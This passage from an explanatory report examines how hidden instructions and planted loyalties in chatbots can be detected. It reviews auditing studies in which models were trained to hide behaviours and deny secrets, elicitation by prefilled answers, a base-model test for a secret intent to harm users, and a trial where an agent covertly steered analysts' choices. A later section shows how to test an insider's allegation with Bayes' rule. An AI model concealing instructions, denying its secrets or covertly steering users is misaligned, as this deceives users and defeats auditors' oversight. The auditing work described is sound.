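The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each audited model and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, when a helper model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to complete as plain text. Tools that examined the audited model's internal calculations were less useful.

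The favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers shows how an investigator can discover an activation condition without guessing it. The investigator rarely found the favoritism through ordinary chat. It then used a tool that had the audited model write the user's messages, and the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. With this tool, it identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

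Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples of the behavior and had been trained more effectively not to confess. An investigator of a real chatbot doesn't know which group the chatbot resembles, so neither percentage can serve as a general detection rate.

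All 56 models had a planted behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model without one. Such errors are a concern because one tool, which altered a model's internal calculations to make it more honest, often produced false admissions of faults, which the investigator then pursued. With this tool, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with ordinary chat.

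*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also compared tools, using models that kept a secret while acting on it. One model gave hints about a secret word, and another tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. For every kind of secret, the best method was to write the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish. Tools that examined the model's internals also helped, but less.

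These results seem to conflict with the Marks study, in which the team without access to the weights failed. One reason may be that some methods researchers call "black-box" are not available to the public. ChatGPT's users cannot write the first words of its answer, remove the chat format or make it generate the user's messages. Most of the successful black-box tools in *AuditBench* depend on such abilities. Open-weight models and some developer APIs allow all of this, but the APIs may not include the instruction that the public chatbot receives.

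Forced openings can also produce false positives, which these success rates don't measure. A model that has to continue "My secret is:" will produce a secret whether or not it has one, much as Qwen3 produced rules when China Media Project started a numbered list for it. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor that there was a secret and what kind it was, so the auditor never had to determine whether one existed.

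### Instructions in the prompt

The models described so far had their secrets stored in their weights. Cywiński and colleagues also built one that received its secret at run time, in a prompt containing the user's question followed by an instruction in Base64, a code that looks like random letters. They trained the model to obey the instruction without revealing it. The instructions concerned the form of the answer, such as replying in Polish or using only capital letters. Readers can often guess such an instruction from the answer, whereas an instruction to treat a chief executive gently would leave less obvious evidence.

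*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, October 2026) tested whether ordinary answers contain traces of a hidden instruction even when no reader can find any. Amram gave a small open-weight model, Olmo 3, a system prompt stating that the model secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so in the present situation, and should therefore be helpful and honest. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram discarded any answer that seemed unusual, so the remaining answers contained no misbehavior to detect.

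He then used a base model, which is a language model before its developer trains it to act as an assistant. The base model calculated how probable each answer was after two different descriptions of the assistant who gave it:

Λ(x) = log P(x | description A) − log P(x | description B)

Here x is the answer, A describes an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user, and B describes an ordinary one. A positive Λ means the answer fits A better. One answer is usually weak evidence, so Amram added up the Λ values for 30 answers. In one example, which compared secret harm with a secret wish for friendship, a bland answer about a lazy group member scored +0.7, meaning it was about twice as probable under the harmful description as under the friendly one.

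Amram reports the results as the probability that a random set of answers from the model with the secret scores higher than a random set from the model without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and the base model reached 0.94. When he asked AI models which system prompt had produced the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the model that had written the answers scored 0.36. The base model also distinguished secret harm from secret friendship, scoring 0.88, so it was detecting more than the presence of a secret.

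With a score of 0.94, a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would detect the secret only about 71% of the time, assuming the values for the two models follow normal curves of equal width. The tester also has to describe the suspected instruction beforehand, so the method suits an auditor with a specific suspicion. Amram also had answers from the same model without the secret. A deployed chatbot may have a long system prompt that affects its style in many harmless ways, and without a reference copy a tester couldn't tell what score to expect from one without the secret.

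Amram's experiment is almost entirely about cause rather than behavior. The model had the instruction but gave normal advice, so someone testing its behavior would have found nothing wrong.

### A lean that experts did not notice

Most hidden instructions that became public were discovered because users noticed something odd. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes a randomized trial in which users had almost nothing odd to notice. Fifty professional analysts each spent about an hour analyzing data with Claude Code to estimate an advisory program's effect on a fictional cooperative's farms and recommend whether to expand or end the program.

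Along the way they made four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision. A hidden system prompt told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

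The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, report that 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's position had been assigned. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

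The trial shows that a lack of complaints is weak evidence against steering. The participants had no particular reason to be suspicious, though, so experts who were looking for a lean might still notice it. The agent influenced people mainly by arguing for one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other. The individual answers contained nothing false, and no participant saw what the agent told someone whose coin had landed the other way.

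On average, 86% of participants chose an option when the agent favored it, and 14% chose it when the agent favored the alternative. Comparing about ten people from each group would be enough to detect a difference that large. In ordinary use, however, an operator would probably have the agent favor the same option for everyone, so there would be no second group to compare.

Looking for an agent that always takes the same side wouldn't help either, because this consistency is normal without a hidden instruction. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. A tester would have to give the same task to a reference copy, which would reveal a lean that went against the model's usual preference. If the operator wanted what the model already preferred, the agent and the copy would give nearly the same advice, and the instruction would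 have almost no effect to detect.

The agent in this trial also had a lean on the final recommendation, but its direct effect was only about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. The four earlier decisions mattered more. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned, the agent's leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who asks a chatbot only for its conclusions could therefore miss steering in its choice of measures, sources or methods.

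The results did not surprise Jana Lasser of the University of Graz. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the task as relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are harder to influence when a task matters to them or when the lean conflicts with their own biases. If so, users should notice political steering more often than these analysts noticed a statistical preference. The analysts could also be expected to defer because they were new to the subject of farming and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis.

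### How far the results transfer

An instruction in a system prompt is probably easier to expose than most of the loyalties in these experiments. The text is in the model's context, and the model may repeat it, as Grok did in February 2025. It is also harder to conceal. The models in *AuditBench* often revealed their planted behaviors when asked, before they received extra training to hide them. An employee who adds a line to a prompt can only add another telling the model not to reveal it, and such instructions barely hindered extraction in Zheng and colleagues' tests.

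There are exceptions. A chatbot that gets its instructions only from pages it retrieves, as WhatsApp's may have done, can't recite them at the start of a conversation. An operator who also controls a model's training can teach it to obey a particular kind of instruction without revealing it, as Cywiński and colleagues did.

The models with planted secrets were also smaller, at 1.5 to 70 billion weights, and far less capable than the leading commercial models. A more capable model might conceal a loyalty better, but it might also follow the loyalty more consistently and so give testers more evidence. Lamerton and Roger found that their three models showed the loyalty equally often in the conversations designed for it. In the static tests at level 5, though, the smallest revealed it in 5% of answers and the largest in 17%. The three models cover too small a range of sizes to predict what would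 happen with Claude or GPT-6.

The auditors were also weaker than the best available. *AuditBench* used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in 2025, to investigate its models. Haiku often used its tools badly or overlooked evidence they had found. In two-thirds of the attempts in which it could have the model complete plain text, it never did. Better investigators would probably succeed more often with the same access.

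The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted was also unusually narrow, since few users ask a chatbot to help with political violence. A deployed system might have blocked such answers with a filter, hiding the loyalty from its intended users and from auditors. Testers could more easily trigger an instruction to praise a politician or protect a chief executive, but a slight difference in tone is harder to prove than a call for violence.

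## Testing an insider's allegation against a chatbot's behavior

In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, auditors detected the model's loyalty to a politician somewhat more often when they knew which politician it was, though they still missed it in most attempts. An insider can supply that name, and perhaps a date, a subject and part of the wording. Testers can check these details against the chatbot's answers even if they have no reason to trust the insider.

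Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company tells a reporter that a colleague added a line to the system prompt on Tuesday 11 August 2026. The line tells the bot to stress the achievements of a state governor named Holt when users ask about flood defenses. The engineer has no copy of the line but remembers that it wrongly gives 2019, rather than 2021, as the year the state's largest flood barrier opened.

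### Predictions to write down first

The reporter should turn the engineer's account into written predictions before asking the chatbot anything. Anyone who reads several hundred answers will find something odd in them and will be tempted to decide afterwards that this was what the engineer meant.

| Part of the allegation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Answers about Holt's flood defenses become more favorable from 11 August | Saved answers from July are just as favorable |
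| Subject | The favoritism appears on floods but not on schools or taxes | Holt gets the same favorable treatment on every subject |
| Direction | The bot stresses Holt's achievements | The answers are neutral or critical |
| Wording | The bot gives 2019 as the year the barrier opened | The bot gives 2021 |
| Matched politicians | Governors with similar flood records get no such help | The bot praises all of them equally |

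The reporter also has to choose in advance the matched governors, the number of answers to collect, and the smallest difference that will count. A lawyer can keep a dated copy of the written plan, or the reporter can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that software computes from the text. The code doesn't reveal the predictions, but anyone who later receives the plan can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

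An outsider could correctly guess that a chatbot favors a popular governor, but a specific detail such as the wrong year is much harder to guess. As an extreme example of such a detail, Lamerton and Roger trained a model, for comparison with their main models, to declare its love for a politician whenever a user wrote "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". An outsider would be very unlikely to type that sentence, but an informant who knew it could demonstrate the hidden behavior with one message.

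The engineer could have noticed the wrong year just by using the chatbot. The reporter should therefore also ask the engineer to predict behavior they haven't seen, preferably including a future change. If the engineer says the company plans to delete the line after the election on 3 November, and the favoritism stops that week, the engineer can't have copied the prediction from the chatbot's earlier answers.

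### Running the test

The reporter needs four groups of answers, covering Holt and the matched governors, on floods and on other subjects. The estimated effect of the alleged line is

effect = (Holt on floods − others on floods) − (Holt on other subjects − others on other subjects)

where each term is the share of favorable answers. Say the four shares are 70%, 50%, 55% and 50%. Holt leads the others by 20 points on floods and by 5 points on other subjects, so the estimated effect is 15 points. The subtraction removes any general tendency to favor Holt, which could come from good press. It can't remove a real difference in the governors' flood records, so the reporter should choose governors whose flood defenses have had similar news coverage. Detecting a 15-point effect reliably takes about 330 answers in each group.

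Whoever grades the answers should not know what the engineer said. Before grading, the reporter can replace the names of people and places with neutral labels. The reporter should ask the chatbot the questions in random order, so that an update in the middle of the test affects all four groups alike.

To check the wrong year, the reporter asks the chatbot when the barrier opened, without mentioning 2019, and asks other companies' chatbots the same question. If they also answer 2019, the mistake probably comes from a web page or training data the models share.

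The date is the hardest prediction to test because the reporter collected no answers before 11 August. Users may still have earlier conversations about Holt in their chat histories. These would be a haphazard sample, but their dates would usually be reliable. A bot that replies in public, as Grok does on X, leaves a much larger record.

Testers should ask for the system prompt last, since such requests are more likely than ordinary questions to attract the operator's attention. They should not quote the alleged line when they ask, because doing so may produce a confirmation even if the line is not in the prompt.

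For each answer, the reporter should save the full conversation, the time, the product and model name, the type of account, the country, and any search results or reasoning trace. The reporter should also keep answers that don't fit the allegation. A second person should repeat part of the test from a different account and location, so that the result doesn't depend on one reporter's settings or honesty.

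The reporter should finish all of this testing before asking the company for comment, because the evidence can disappear quickly. xAI took only hours to stop Grok from repeatedly bringing up South Africa, and WhatsApp's hidden text was gone ten days after Saltman's company found it on 8 October 2026. The company should still get a chance to respond before publication. If the favoritism stops within a day of the request, while answers about the other governors stay the same, someone at the company probably removed the cause. An innocent company might also hurry to fix an embarrassing fault, so a quick repair is stronger evidence that the cause was easy to remove than that the company is guilty.

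### How much a result should change the odds

Bayes' rule describes how far a result should change someone's belief:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the allegation is true, divided by its probability if the allegation is false. "The allegation" means only that someone added the line and that the bot follows it. The numbers below are illustrative.

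Suppose the reporter initially gives the allegation a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A general bias toward Holt would appear 80% of the time if the allegation is true, and still 20% of the time if it is false, because chatbots treat politicians unequally for many other reasons. The ratio of 80% to 20% is 4, so finding the bias raises the odds to 4 to 9. That is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, so the allegation is still more likely to be false than true.

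The wrong year is stronger evidence. Suppose the bot would give 2019 in half of such tests if the allegation is true, and in 0.5% if it is false. The ratio is 100, so the odds become 100 to 9 and the probability that the allegation is true rises to about 92%. Multiplying the two ratios would give 98%, but only if the two results are independent. They probably aren't, because a flattering article that contained the wrong year could produce both.

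Testers can estimate some of these numbers. If they run the bias test on 20 other politicians and four get equally favorable treatment, 20% is a reasonable estimate of how often such a bias appears without an instruction. They can then ask the bot for the opening years of a few hundred other public works. If it gets 5% wrong, and any particular wrong year accounts for a tenth of the mistakes, the chance of it giving a specific wrong year is 0.5%. The initial 10% is harder to justify. Someone who started at 1% would reach only about 4% after finding the general bias and about 50% after finding the wrong year.

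The same calculation applies to negative results. If the bias test finds nothing, the ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25, and belief in the allegation falls from 10% to less than 3%. But if there is a 70% chance that the company has already deleted the line, a true allegation would produce a negative result 62% of the time, compared with 80% for a false one, and belief falls only to about 8%. Assuming the line hasn't been deleted, a correct answer about the year lowers belief to about 5%, because the bot would often get the year right even with the line in its prompt. The absence of a detail can therefore be weak evidence against the allegation even when its presence would nearly prove it.

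A test can also miss the line because nobody met its activation condition. If the line applies only to users in Holt's state, a reporter elsewhere will find nothing, and the engineer may not have known about the restriction. A reporter who gets a negative result should ask the engineer what other conditions might apply. Any new condition needs its own test, because an allegation that is simply revised after each negative result can't be disproved.

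### What the test adds to each of the four claims

The test by itself can settle only the claim about the bot's behavior. With enough answers, the reporter can establish that the bot favors Holt on floods and does not favor similar governors. Without old conversations, the reporter can't be sure when this began.

The evidence about the cause is weaker but can still be good. Favoritism on a single subject, combined with a specific factual mistake, fits an added sentence better than a general preference learned in training. However, the sentence could be outside the prompt, either in a document the bot retrieves or, like Claude's "soul document", in its training data. Settling this would require the prompt's edit history for 11 August and a test by the company with and without the sentence.

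The bot's answers don't show who wrote the instruction. If the bot gives the wrong year, the engineer probably saw the instruction, which makes the rest of their account more credible, but only on matters they were in a position to know. For example, the engineer may have read the instruction in a shared file but only heard over lunch that Holt's campaign had asked for it. The reporter should ask how the engineer knows each detail and record what the engineer saw separately from what they heard.

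The engineer may even have written the line. Someone with permission to edit a prompt can make their own predictions come true, and no test of the chatbot would reveal this. Ruling this out requires an edit log that shows which account made the change and login records that show who was using that account.

Comparing the bot's answers about Holt with its answers about similar politicians gives a little evidence of the line's purpose. If the bot stresses every governor's flood defenses, someone may have wanted to avoid causing panic during flood season. If it does so only for Holt, favoritism is more likely, but an employee might also have overcorrected after Holt's office complained about an earlier error. To establish the purpose, the reporter would need internal messages about the line or testimony from someone who took part in the decision.

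### The company's reply

A company's explanation, like an employee's allegation, is testimony from people with their own motives. A company may prefer to blame a bug for something an executive ordered, or a junior employee for something a manager approved. An employee may want revenge, money or attention. The reporter should ask how likely each would be to give the same account if it were false, without assuming from these motives that either is lying.

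A company's flat denial is usually weak evidence. If an innocent company would deny the allegation 95% of the time and a guilty one 80% of the time, a denial lowers the probability that the allegation is true from 10% to just under 9%. An admission is much stronger evidence because an innocent company would rarely make one. But a company can admit to something small and leave out something larger.

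A company's reply can be accurate without addressing the whole allegation. "We have never told our chatbot to support a candidate" could be true even if the alleged instruction exists, since it mentions only flood defenses. WhatsApp blamed a bug, which explained why outsiders could see its hidden notes but not why someone had written the one about regulators.

The reporter can turn the company's explanation into predictions, as with the engineer's allegation. Suppose the company blames its search tool. If it is right, the favoritism should disappear when the user turns search off and, with search on, should extend to other politicians whom the same websites praise. xAI's explanation for Grok 4's searches for Musk's views was credible because it matched the results of tests that Willison had already run. In February 2025, xAI blamed a lone employee, an explanation that outsiders could not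 test.

### Real allegations that outsiders checked

Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI employee's claim about a hidden political instruction, although a limited search could have missed one. Outsiders have checked other kinds of insider allegations against AI systems' outputs.

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, made an allegation that was easy to test. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, about Copilot Designer, which generates images from written descriptions. According to Fortune (2024), he gave the example of the prompt "car accident", which sometimes produced a picture that included a sexualized image of a woman. Windows Central reports that CNBC generated images similar to those he had described, and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* describes further tests that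 produced offensive pictures.

Jones had named both the input and an unlikely output, so these results strongly supported his claim about behavior. He also said Microsoft had ignored his repeated warnings, which only emails or witnesses could confirm. He did not allege that anyone had ordered the images. Copilot Designer later appeared to filter its output heavily, according to a CNBC report summarized by the Genetic Literacy Project. Someone who tried his prompt only after that might have concluded he was wrong.

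Even before the filtering, a brief test could have missed the behavior. If the woman appeared in one picture in ten, a reporter who generated five pictures would have had a 59% chance of not seeing her.

Outsiders confirmed something close to the allegation about Meta's Llama 4, but not the allegation itself. According to an April 2025 rumor attributed to a former Meta employee, the company had trained the model on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called the allegations "simply not true", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

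Meanwhile, the business professor Ethan Mollick compared the released model's answers with those of the version on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and found them very different. LMArena then published more than 2,000 head-to-head results. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a model customized to appeal to voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled this one experimental.

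Meta later admitted to using specialized, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, according to Fortune (2026). Yann LeCun, the company's departing chief AI scientist, also said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that LeCun had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the original Llama, so he may have known this only secondhand.

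The comparison and the later statements show that Meta promoted its model with results from versions that the public could not use. They don't show that Meta trained the model on the test questions. The rumor may therefore be false, as Al-Dahle said, even though it led people to discover that the published results were misleading.

An informant can also build a story around public information. In early July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei's research lab denied this a day later, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Someone who claimed to work for Huawei then alleged on GitHub that the company had used other developers' models, as Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reports.

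The supposed employee may have been telling the truth, but anyone who had read HonestAGI's analysis could have made the same allegation, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence. The analysis compared the models' weights, not their answers, and zhangxinyue (2025) reports that critics thought its statistic was too crude to establish copying. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found it in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine (*Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*), so anyone can still compare what was public with what the supposed employee added.

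The same check applies to the wrong year in the Holt example. If users had been joking about the error online since July, a dishonest informant could have predicted it just as well as an honest one. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and belief would stay at about 10%. A search for earlier mentions should come before the calculation.

### The Missouri attorney general's letters

Officials sometimes infer a hidden instruction from a chatbot's answers alone. On 9 July 2025 the office of Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' treatment of Donald Trump. The letters relied on a test by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of a conservative media watchdog. On 23 June its researchers had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put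 Trump last, Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Copilot refused to answer.

In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) stated that Copilot was one of the three chatbots that had ranked Trump last, and demanded all documents about the training data, weighting or design behind this ranking. Copilot had never given such a ranking. Bailey's staff had the correct list, because the Missouri Attorney General's Office named the three chatbots as Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI in its press release about the letters, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*.

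The office also treated the rankings as a sign of intent, writing in the press release that AI "appears to deliberately down rank" leaders like Trump. But a ranking of five presidents has to put someone last, and there is no agreed order for this question. The order depends, for example, on how much weight one gives to moving the US embassy to Jerusalem compared with Trump's remarks after the 2017 violence in Charlottesville. MRC reported only one answer from each chatbot, so nobody could tell whether Gemini would have given the same ranking if asked again.

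Three competing companies are also unlikely to have written the same hidden instruction independently. Their chatbots more likely relied on similar news coverage. Meta AI's answer referred to "the provided search results", which suggests that search contributed to its ranking. MRC used DeepSeek without web search, so the chatbots were not all tested under the same conditions.

Neither MRC nor Bailey's office found it suspicious that Grok and DeepSeek ranked Trump first, although a hidden instruction could favor Trump as easily as harm him. An MRC vice-president instead praised Musk for greater clarity than his competitors. If the researchers had written down beforehand what would count as bias, they would have had to investigate results that favored Trump as well as those that went against him. Strom, in *How NOT to test AI models*, called the test woefully inadequate.

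Bailey did ask for the right kind of evidence in his letters. He wanted to know whether the companies had a policy of treating people differently because of their politics, and he requested records of any decision to treat Trump differently. These requests would have been sensible if an employee had described such a decision. Without an informant or a proper test, he had little reason to expect such records to exist.

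Demands like these can also encourage the kind of steering they are meant to expose, because a company that wanted to avoid another letter could quietly tell its chatbot to rank Trump higher. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes the letters as part of a pressure campaign and says Bailey was in effect complaining that the companies did not censor their models enough.

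MRC's next test was somewhat better. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* reports that in mid-July, MRC researchers asked seven chatbots to answer in one word whether various leaders were good, changing only the name and title in the question. This resembles a matched control, but the leaders included both Abraham Lincoln and Andrew Johnson, whom historians place near opposite ends of their rankings. A chatbot with no hidden instruction would also give different answers about those two.
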